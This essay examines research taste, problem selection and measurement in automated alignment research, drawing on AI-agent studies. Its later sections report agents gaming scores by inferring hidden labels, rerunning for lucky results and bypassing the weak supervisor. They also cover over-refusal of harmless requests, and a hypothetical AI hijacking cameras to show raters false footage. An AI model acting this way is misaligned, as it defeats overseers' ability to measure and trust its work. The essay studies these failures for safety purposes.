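# Research taste and problem selection as the last human role in automated alignment research

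## What research taste is and where people still decide in automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* stresses that "aligned" describes a system's motives, not its knowledge or morality. An aligned system might try to meet a request and be too stupid to succeed, or might faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour, change something in the training and look again.

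AI agents now do a growing share of alignment research, and the work is called automated alignment research when agents do a large part of the proposing, experimenting and writing. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent set up to propose, run and improve alignment experiments in a loop. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave nine AARs the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents' best method scored far higher than the best result two of the researchers got from a week of tuning older methods. But the researchers had chosen the problem, built the test sets and decided how to score the results before any agent started. People in the field often call the skill behind such choices research taste, and it may be the last part of the work that people keep.

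### Six decisions in one project

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A model might correctly say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologise and switch to Sydney when the user replies that this seems wrong. Sycophancy is a current research problem, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) counts it among the failures that public benchmarks can already measure. As a hypothetical example, suppose a small team wants to reduce it.

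The team has already chosen its *problem*, sycophancy. It could have worked instead on deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety training) or dangers that no current model poses. It also has to choose which kind of sycophancy to study. Caving on a plain fact and praising a bad business plan may have different causes, and the team may learn more from studying one than the other.

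Next it needs a *measure*. It might take a thousand questions that the model answers correctly, have a simulated user object without giving a reason, and count how often the model abandons the right answer. That count is an alignment proxy, something measurable that stands in for alignment. Its obvious flaw is that a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though it would also ignore users' valid corrections.

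Then the team picks an *approach*. It could train the model further on dialogues in which an assistant politely holds its ground. Or it could try to repair the reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and whose score steers the training of the first. If the human raters liked agreement, the reward model gives higher scores to agreement, and repairing it might help more than any number of new dialogues. The team can't try everything, so someone has to choose without knowing which approach will work.

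*Execution* means writing the training code, generating the dialogues, running the jobs and computing the score. Agents have taken over more of this work than of any other part of the research. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, now writes almost all of the research code.

Suppose the share of dropped answers falls from 40% to 8%, but the model also starts arguing with users who are right. The team must then *interpret* the result. The new dialogues may have included too few users with valid corrections, which is an uninteresting problem and easy to fix. Or the model may have learned to disagree instead of weighing reasons, in which case the approach itself is wrong. The team must decide whether to spend a week finding out or note the oddity and move on.

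The last step is the *overall judgement* of how much all this evidence shows about the next model. If a trained model caves less on trivia questions, that is some evidence that training can make a model more candid, but much weaker evidence that a more capable model would admit mistakes in work that nobody can check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of this step an overall safety assessment. There, it is an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.

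Real projects do not follow this order. The team would probably return to its measure after seeing the argumentative model, and might return to the problem itself after a bad enough surprise.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also describe how decisions might pass from people to agents. Early on, agents optimise against metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and broad directions and put together the safety assessment. They count Wen and colleagues' agents as an example of this early stage. Later, agents invent the metrics and research paradigms, propose directions and increasingly write the safety assessments. People still steer and allocate resources, much as a funding body does when it reviews the results of a grant.

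### Taste, and why it resists writing down

Research taste is the ability to tell, before the results are in, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, though usage varies. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines it narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems. The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* defines it more loosely, as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Some researchers apply the term to every open-ended decision in a project, including which finding should lead the paper.

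Research taste, as defined here, covers judgments made before the results are in. Examples are choosing to study sycophancy, suspecting the reward model, and guessing that an argumentative model deserves a week of somebody's time. Interpreting what the finished experiments show about the next model is a different skill, because it involves weighing evidence that already exists. That skill may be just as hard to automate, but it can fail for different reasons.

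Taste also differs from skill in execution, though a good paper needs both. An engineer can run a faultless experiment whose result would change nobody's mind, and someone who is good at choosing problems can botch a training run and abandon a good idea as a result. In people, the two seem to develop together. Olah warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before getting hands-on experience. If he is right, a lab whose junior researchers stop running experiments may later have too few senior researchers with taste, though this is conjecture.

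Olah thinks research taste is slow to learn because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. Most of his exercises provide feedback that takes less effort to get but is noisier. In one, the researcher lists some ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements. In another, the researcher watches what happens when somebody else publishes an idea they once had themselves.

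The mentor in the first exercise can often score an idea 3 well before she can say what is wrong with it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of tacit knowledge in 1966 by saying that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise faces and ride bicycles without being able to state the rules they follow. This limited automation for decades, because programmers can only code rules that somebody can state. The economist David Autor named the problem in his 2014 paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He noted that computer scientists hoped to get round it with machines that learn from human examples, which can infer rules that people apply without understanding them. So we shouldn't expect a usable rulebook for choosing alignment problems, but a model that has seen enough good and bad choices might still learn the pattern.

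Labelled examples of research ideas are scarce, and their quality depends on who labels them. Pictures of faces are plentiful and mostly have the right names attached, but research ideas get only a handful of verdicts a year, or else ratings from mentors, which record what the mentors like. Olah asks readers to consider where their own community's taste has been wrong in the last few years. He quotes Christian Szegedy, who attributes most of his research errors to listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but also warns of survivorship bias. A model trained on mentors' ratings would learn their mistakes too.

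### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How far people can trust a model with a task depends a good deal on how well they can check its work. Bowkis and colleagues, following an earlier essay by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem, since people can judge well whether a photograph shows a bus even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it one.

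Hard-to-supervise tasks are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. A laboratory can reduce random errors by averaging the verdicts of more reviewers, but if all the reviewers err in the same direction, adding more only increases confidence in the wrong verdict. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

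Their list of hard-to-supervise tasks includes steering a body of research, which involves judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough. This is more or less problem selection for an entire research program. They argue that alignment has no safe equivalent to the experiments that eventually showed physicists they were wrong about the aether, because a laboratory that wrongly believes a system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

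TASTE, a benchmark of models' judgement about safety research proposals, separates taste that experiments can soon check from taste that nothing can soon check. Someone who picks the reward model over the new dialogues will know within days whether the sycophancy score fell. In Wen and colleagues' set-up, a single training run took less than two hours, so an agent could test several such choices in a day. No experiment of that length can settle whether sycophancy was the right problem to work on, or whether giving in to users on trivia questions has much to do with candour in a system cleverer than its overseers.

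The distinction between quickly and slowly checked taste doesn't quite match the one between crisp and fuzzy. Choosing an approach is fuzzy at the moment of choice, because experts disagree about what will work, but an experiment then settles it. The TASTE researchers expect developers to build benchmarks for the quickly checked kind and hill-climb on them, repeatedly changing a method and keeping whatever raises the score. Models would then improve at that kind of taste by default. The researchers are uncertain whether the improvement would carry over to the slowly checked kind, because if climbing one hard-to-verify benchmark transferred well to others, models would probably be much stronger by now.

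Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is "outcome-gradable" and that most of today's alignment research is not. They hope that handing such problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones.

That division of labour is harder to trust because the six decisions do not separate cleanly into crisp execution for the agents and fuzzy judgement for the people. In a reply under *Alignment is not solved*, a reader points out that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy calls, such as what to plot or which patterns look interesting enough to flag. Bowkis and colleagues find the same in automated red teaming, where an agent probing another model for failures has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what happened. In the sycophancy project, an agent that writes the simulated objections decides how plausible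 and how insistent they are. This determines part of what the score measures, and the person who chose the score may never notice that she has delegated that decision.

### The origin of the plan

Leike proposed automating alignment research in 2022, before the agents that can now do some of it existed. He was working on alignment at OpenAI when he wrote *A minimal viable product for alignment*. People may be unable to fully solve alignment on their own, he reasoned, but they may not have to if they can build a system capable and aligned enough to help align its successors. Much of the plan depends on ideas being easier to evaluate than to generate. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and he wondered what the best of a hundred or a million ideas from a future model would look like. In this plan, people do little except use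 their taste to choose among such ideas.

One early reply said that weak AI systems that help with alignment are extremely important, but that delegation could still fail in many ways, so it was also important to do alignment research in advance.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team had four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. It later collapsed, as Transformer recounts, and Leike now pursues the same goal at Anthropic.

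The 2023 plan included automating research taste. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike divided the work into two parts. The first was ordinary machine-learning research, which meant implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second was the rest of alignment, including deciding which experiments to run. He expected the field at large to automate the first part and saw automating the second as his own team's job.

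Filan doubted this, saying that a system would need the big picture in mind to suggest a good next step, and that working out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the difficulty. Leike answered that one could put the broader goals into the prompt and train on small tasks, with a person judging whether a proposed direction looked better than any she could have thought of herself. This repeats the 2022 claim about evaluation. It holds only to the extent that people can judge directions soundly, and Bowkis and colleagues think they often cannot do so on hard-to-supervise tasks.

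By 2026 Leike allowed that taste might turn out to be the bottleneck, but he suggested that agents could compensate by trying many things that better taste would have ruled out. People or models could then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones. He added that taste-based decisions take only a very small fraction of his team's research time. That seems a fair argument about productivity, but the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance, because a problem chosen in an afternoon can commit months of work.

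### Two readings of "last human role"

Filan asked Leike whether he would still have a job once human-level automated researchers were running. Leike said he would be excited to be replaced, and that typically the AI does 99% or 99.9% of the work and people do the rest. This part of his answer suggests that people keep a decision because they are still better at making it, which is a forecast that stops applying to each decision as models catch up.

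He then said that people should stay in the loop even when they are "long past really being able to understand everything" the AI systems are doing. On this reading, people should keep certain decisions whether or not they are better at them than the AI systems.

If a model reliably chose better alignment problems than the best researchers, that would refute the first reading but not the second. Someone can accept that a system has excellent judgement and still not want it to direct research into whether systems like it are safe.

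The first reading requires someone to judge who is better at choosing problems, and if the task is hard to supervise, that person's judgement is also in doubt. The difficulty for the second reading is explaining what a person contributes by approving a research direction she cannot follow. The comparison with a funding body helps a little, because funders do decide between applicants who know far more than they do. But funders can usually wait to see which grants succeeded, while an alignment team may have to choose its next problem, or clear its next model, well before anyone knows whether the last choice was a good one.

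## Choosing which alignment problems to work on

The biologist Uri Alon notes in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009) that scientists rarely discuss how to choose problems and are expected to learn by watching their teachers. His method compares problems by feasibility and interest. Feasibility is how easy the problem is given the lab's skills and equipment, measured by, for example, the expected time to finish. Interest is how much verifiable knowledge the project would add. A researcher can rule out any problem that another beats on both measures. Among the rest, the more interesting problems are less feasible, and Alon thinks the right trade-off depends on career stage. A new graduate student needs an easy problem that gives quick feedback, while the new head of a lab may want a grand challenge to divide into smaller projects over ten years. Alon makes newcomers to his lab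 wait three months before they commit to a problem.

The mathematician Richard Hamming (2008) thought that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems that he himself believes will not be important. In *You and Your Research*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 1986, he recalled asking the chemists at lunch in Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later which important problems they were working on. He then asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important, and after that he had to eat lunch elsewhere.

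Hamming did not consider a problem important unless someone had a reasonable attack on it, so he excluded antigravity, even though solving it would guarantee a Nobel Prize. He also said that great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. His first remark implies that these problems would already have an attack, so he presumably meant problems for which one seemed within reach.

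Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that he picks projects in two ways. Sometimes he starts from a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. At other times he notices that something seems to be working, spends a day on quick experiments, and sends colleagues a short write-up to see whether they think it matters. The second method led him to start testing models for situational awareness (whether a model can tell that it is being trained or tested). He had never ranked the topic against others, but he knew that people cared about it and had an idea for a prompt. He warns junior researchers against relying on this method unless a mentor can tell them whether the general direction makes sense.

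In *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*, Dane Sherburn asks whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. He also imagines the possible results and asks whether any would change his mind.

These accounts boil down to four criteria:

- Importance: how much would a solution matter?
- Tractability: does anyone have a reasonable attack on the problem?
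- Neglect: would somebody else solve it anyway?
- What a result would change: would any likely outcome alter what people believe or do next?

Sycophancy, the problem in the hypothetical project, scores well on tractability because a team can measure it today. It scores badly on neglect because it is among the ten failures that Chen and colleagues have already set agents to work on. Its score on the last criterion depends on which version of the problem the team studies. Few people would be surprised to learn that training can stop a model from abandoning correct trivia answers when users push back. Finding that the same model still flatters users about their business plans would be more informative.

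Hamming and Alon barely mention neglect in their advice, but it matters a good deal in a field this small. Transformer estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. If they all choose the same few problems, other problems may have nobody working on them.

### Importance depends on systems that do not exist yet

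An alignment researcher often has to guess how much a problem will matter in systems that nobody has built, without anything like the death counts a biologist can use to compare two diseases. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If he is right, the problems that matter most may barely show up in any model he can test.

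These forecasts vary widely and can change fast. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Under his new estimate, a project that would remove one hundredth of that risk is worth only a tenth to a fifth of what it was worth before. Researchers who agree about every experiment can therefore disagree about which problem to spend the next year on, which is one reason experts rate proposals differently.

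Paul Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, tries to choose problems with less reliance on forecasts. He looks for training methods that would avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, however the facts about future AI turn out. He alternates between proposing a method and telling a plausible story about how it fails. In one of his examples, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show if it followed a plan, and people rate the predicted footage. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, it might find a plan that covertly takes control of the cameras and shows false footage that the raters would like. Christiano did not know whether this would ever happen, but its plausibility was enough for him to reject the method and look for another.

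Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he could tell no plausible story of how it leads to misalignment. He thought even a failed search would probably identify simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable. The approach still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which stories are plausible, and Christiano concedes that his statement of the problem is very imprecise. The approach could also lead a researcher to work for years on failures that never occur.

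The opposite approach is to work on whatever goes wrong in the latest model. Leike told Transformer that Anthropic can evolve its safeguards incrementally along with its models. This approach makes choosing problems much easier, because researchers can count the failures. But it also relies on a forecast that each model will resemble the last closely enough for people to notice mistakes while they can still fix them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, fears there won't be enough time to notice and fix them.

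### Three types of work that agents might take over

How far agents can help depends on the type of work a problem calls for. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (Forethought, November 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. He thinks they differ in what automating them would require and lead to, and in how much damage a subtly misaligned agent could do.

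Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has chosen the goal. In the sycophancy project, an agent might test which training dialogues reduce the share of dropped answers. Cotton-Barratt expects this work to be automated soon because it needs much the same abilities as research into making AI more capable, which companies are automating anyway, so he sees little need to speed it up. He worries that automated experiments may become plentiful before the other types of work catch up, which would make it more urgent to specify which numbers the agents should try to improve.

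He counts choosing those numbers as conceptual research, along with theoretical work on what alignment means and how to achieve it. For sycophancy, that includes deciding how a model ought to respond when a user disagrees with it. He admits that researchers currently design benchmarks and run experiments together, and that the design is often the hardest part. He separates the two because agents could plausibly take over the experiments without taking over the design. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Developers could collect training data for it, build benchmarks of conceptual skill, or find ways to get more out of existing models. Cotton-Barratt worries that this would contribute to some dangerous technologies, but on balance thinks it is probably worth doing.

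Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering and empirical research to science. An agent might read the training data for a company's next model and flag conversations that reward flattery, or monitor a model while it trains. In the extreme case, he imagines an AI that cares enough about being aligned to reflect on each update to itself and steer its own training toward alignment. This could apply all of the AI's intelligence to the task. But developers would find it hard to be confident that the AI started with good enough intentions, and a slightly misaligned system might become more misaligned as it reflected.

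A lab that sorts its candidate problems this way can see roughly where agents will speed up its work, although agents that run experiments also make small conceptual choices.

### The drift towards measurable problems

Agents help more with some problems than others, and this can change which problem looks best even when the problems' importance stays the same. Suppose a lab must choose between two problems. Solving the first would be worth 10 units, and a benchmark can measure progress on it. Solving the second would be worth 100, but nobody knows how to measure progress on it. Agents can try hundreds of methods against the benchmark, so they greatly improve the lab's chances on the first problem. Their coding and literature searches help only a little with the second.

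| Invented problem | Value if solved | Chance without agents | Chance with agents | Expected value without agents | Expected value with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | 10 | 10% | 80% | 1 | 8 |
| Unmeasurable | 100 | 2% | 3% | 2 | 3 |

The unmeasurable problem is twice as good a bet as the measurable one without agents, but with agents the measurable one is nearly three times as good. A lab that picks the project with the best expected value each quarter will therefore drift towards measurable problems, even if nobody there believes they matter more, and its publications and promotions will probably follow.

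Something like this selection is already happening. Chen and colleagues had their agents work on failures that have public benchmarks, because progress is hard to measure without them. That is a good reason to start with those failures, but it is unrelated to how much they matter.

A comment under Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by measures such as revenue, while people must rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. If so, agents may speed up the building of powerful systems more than the work of making them safe.

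The conclusion of the invented example is also less certain than the table suggests. If agents raised the chance of success on the unmeasurable problem to 8% instead of 3%, the two problems would tie. The lab can test its 80% estimate by running the agents for a few weeks, but it has no comparable way to tell whether the other figure should be 3% or 8%. The value of 100 is also a forecast.

### Whether people should follow

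The best argument for following the drift toward measurable work is that this work may make the rest easier. Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, thinks much alignment research looks like normal science. He suggests automating the research that people can check, then using it to help automate conceptual research. In the invented example, each percentage point added to the chance of solving the unmeasurable problem is worth one unit. If solving the measurable problem added ten points, those points would be worth as much as the measurable solution itself.

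The plan works only if skill at measurable problems carries over to the others, and does so early enough, neither of which is certain. Carlsmith himself sees a danger in waiting for other sciences to work out how to evaluate AI research, because the answer could come so late in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, that little time remains for alignment.

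David Demitri Africa argued in March 2026 for working on the problems where agents help least. He said AI can suggest ways to turn a vague worry into a precise problem, but a person still has to judge whether the precise version captures the original worry. He thought this unlikely to change within 18 months. As implementing experiments takes less work, he argued, the field should stop funding people to do it and invest in senior researchers with good taste. The case for investing in senior researchers is more convincing than the case for cutting implementation jobs, because cutting junior posts could also reduce the later supply of people with taste. He also advised watching for a sudden jump in models' reasoning that would make this judgment automatable too, which is a serious possibility given how fast models have been improving.

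An earlier dispute over Perez's methods concerned the same point. A reader objected that starting from what is quick and what other people talk about would reliably produce publications with almost no counterfactual impact, because someone else would have done similar work. Perez replied that they probably disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of execution. He thought too few people were carrying out the promising research programmes that already existed. That defence was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker if agents now do much of the execution.

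The table compares whole projects, but a researcher deciding where to spend her own time needs to know how much she would add to each. To extend the invented example, suppose agents working alone have a 75% chance of solving the measurable problem and her help raises it to 80%, which adds half a unit of expected value. On the unmeasurable problem, suppose she raises the chance from 1% to 3%. That adds two units, four times as much, even though the project as a whole has a lower expected value. She should therefore work on the unmeasurable problem, while the agents should follow the drift toward measurable ones.

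This depends on agents needing little supervision. If they had only a 50% chance on the measurable problem without her, perhaps because they kept exploiting flaws in the benchmark, her help there would be worth three units and she should stay. So before a lab moves its people to vaguer problems, it should find out how well its agents do without their help.

A researcher could also follow Cotton-Barratt's advice about specifying better numbers and look for a sound measure of progress on the problem that lacks one. If she found one and it gave agents even a 10% chance of solving the problem, the problem would be worth 10 units, more than the other problem. If the measure were unsound, the agents would end up solving something else.

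### Spreading effort across problems

An alignment lab has reason to spread its work across several problems, because its estimates of their importance are unreliable and the returns on each problem diminish. An estimate can change tenfold after an afternoon of rethinking, and the tenth team on a problem usually finds less than the first. Cheap agents make returns diminish sooner. Once a lab has an 80% chance of solving the measurable problem in the example, further work on it can add at most two units.

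Christiano argued for spreading effort even though he was excited about his own approach. He saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work mattered, so the field should not wait for theory. He also thought experiments might produce surprises that changed how people saw the whole problem, and he wanted to find those early. The same logic suggests choosing problems that matter under different forecasts. Ten projects on the flaws of current chatbots would all lose much of their value if future systems failed in some unrelated way. A lab would be better protected if it planned some projects on the assumption that the next systems will resemble today's and others on the assumption that they won't.

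Labs also have good reasons to concentrate on a few problems. Some problems need a large team, and ten researchers spread over ten of them may solve none. Others have deadlines. Perez was working on adversarial robustness, which includes resistance to jailbreaks, partly because he expected jailbroken models to do serious harm fairly soon. A lab facing such a deadline can't treat all its problems as long-term bets. The great scientists Hamming described concentrated too, but only after years of keeping other problems in mind, so that they recognised a chance to solve one when it came.

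Perhaps none of this is unique to agents, since human fields follow fashion too. Perez says he took up situational awareness partly because people were talking about it. Alon says the "loud voice" of other people's interests, at conferences and in the department, drowns out a scientist's own sense of what is interesting. It would be unfair to compare agents with an imaginary field in which everyone chooses problems independently.

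Still, some human researchers don't follow the fashion. Alon thinks each scientist sees the world through a personal filter, and that the resulting variety of styles and questions is the basis of a creative science. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and probably much the same filter, and agents tend to make similar choices even when they are given the problem and choose only the method. If agents also chose the problems, the field could lose the minority who work on something else. If people keep choosing the problems, agents might instead help that minority, because a researcher with an unpopular idea could test it without first persuading colleagues to help.

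Hamming noticed that people who worked with their office doors closed got more done in the short run, but ten years later seemed to be working on slightly the wrong problems. He couldn't prove that the door was the cause. To guard against this himself, he spent Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his time, on the larger questions in his field. A lab could similarly reserve a fixed share of its computing budget for problems on which its agents show no measurable progress. It would have to set the share in advance, because if it compared expected values each quarter, it would keep choosing to spend the money elsewhere.

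## Choosing the measure of progress

Once a team has chosen a problem, it has to decide how to measure progress. A rough measure does little harm when people run the experiments themselves, because they read the outputs and notice when the score rises without real progress. When agents optimize a score, they may try hundreds of methods, and nobody reads most of the outputs. If the score differs from what the team really wants, the agents will probably find methods that raise it without achieving the team's goal. Much of the judgement in the project is therefore made by whoever chooses the score, before the work starts.

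### The weak-to-strong study

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. The weak model labels a set of examples, some incorrectly, and the strong model trains on those labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the strong model perform as well as it would if it had trained on the correct answers.

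The weak model had half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and the strong one had four billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. On two other datasets, they had to judge whether a solution to a maths problem, or a piece of code, was correct.

The researchers scored each method by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

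Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy when trained with only the weak model's supervision, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that matches the weak model scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

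PGR becomes unreliable when the gap is small. In the example, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, but if the ceiling were only 62%, it would change PGR by 0.5. Wen and colleagues chose these two models partly because the gap between them was large. PGR also requires correct answers, both to find the ceiling and to mark the student. People who supervise a system that knows more than they do won't have those answers, so they would have to hope that a method with a high PGR also works where PGR can't be computed.

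The nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own isolated computing environment and shared findings and code with the others. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server and get back a PGR as many times as they wanted. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The human baseline was 0.23, which two of the researchers reached by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

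A forum post, *takes on automating alignment*, suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but running many experiments cheaply is the agents' main advantage. A more serious weakness is that the agents had unlimited feedback from the test set on which they scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made it a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, rather than a real test.

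Testing the methods on other datasets gives better evidence. The researchers applied two of them to the maths and coding datasets, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, and the strong model was much worse at judging code.

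The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented it badly, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting the model's preferences. One failed attempt with one method doesn't settle much, but the researchers do say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

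### Whether many experiments can replace taste

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

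In development runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. A fixed sequence of steps hurt their results because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it. They did much worse when they started from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, many of which sounded principled but failed. The researchers didn't repeat these comparisons at full scale.

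Leike, one of the researchers, has suggested that agents could make up for missing taste by trying many things, and the study's write-ups cautiously agree. Anthropic writes that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". Wen and colleagues write that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". They point out that an elegant method can lose to a simple one.

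The argument is reasonable for choosing approaches if a test that is easy to run can identify the best one. An agent with a hundred ideas and no trustworthy score still needs someone to judge which idea is good. Volume also did not produce all the diversity in this study, because the agents converged until people gave them different starting points.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". This leaves out the work of building the score, including the substantial effort Wen and colleagues put into making the datasets hard to game. In the coding data, for example, they balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty so a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the question looked. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing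 and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That would leave people an important job for now, although Bowkis and colleagues describe plans in which agents design the evaluations too.

### How agents gamed the score

The agents still found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, some exploited the fact that the most common answer to a question was usually right, which let them ignore the weak supervisor. On code, agents could run the programs to see whether they worked, which also made the supervisor unnecessary. Others ran the same training many times and kept the luckiest result, or used the server's replies to work out some of the hidden labels.

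None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting how often agents could ask for a score helped only when the limit was about ten requests over hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the gamed entries they caught, and they used the chat dataset for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game.

Wen and colleagues had set aside harder maths and coding questions to test whether methods worked beyond the training data. Some shortcuts that exploited patterns in the datasets did well on those questions too, presumably because the researchers had built the harder sets in much the same way as the training data. A team therefore needs to test a method on data that someone else assembled for a different purpose.

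Cheating is common enough that a research lead should plan for it, but its frequency varies a lot with the set-up. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran the same task twice, first with a loophole in the score and then with the loophole closed. The results supported earlier findings that coding agents write answers to fit a score they can see, and that held-out tests expose this.

Chen and colleagues monitored their agents more closely and confirmed cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The low rate is encouraging, but a monitor can count only the cheating it recognises, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

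In one case, optimising a score coincided with less cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote a research agent and selected versions by a numeric grade. The first agent gamed the score in 55% of cases on a kind of task that the grade didn't cover, and a much later one did so in 32%. There were only 38 test cases and no way to tell which rewrites were responsible, so this is weak evidence that the trend would continue. But it counts against the idea that selecting on a number always leads to more cheating.

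### How a measure fails

A measure can fail without any cheating, because it rewards something other than the aim. Chen and colleagues showed this by having agents optimise one benchmark at a time. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing, the agents closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark they optimised. Their best-scoring method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and did worse than the untrained model on a third.

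They then repeated the experiment with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks the teams had not seen was close to zero. The easiest way to resist jailbreaks is to refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, the methods Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the separate check on refusals, such a model would have looked like the best result.

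One remedy is to score several benchmarks together. Chen and colleagues use the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, which multiplies the shares instead of adding them. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents have to improve on every benchmark. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) recommends that feedback to research agents also reward novelty, validity and generality, because rewarding the final score alone may reinforce shortcuts. That seems right, but those qualities are harder to score than accuracy, and each would need its own measure, which could also fail.

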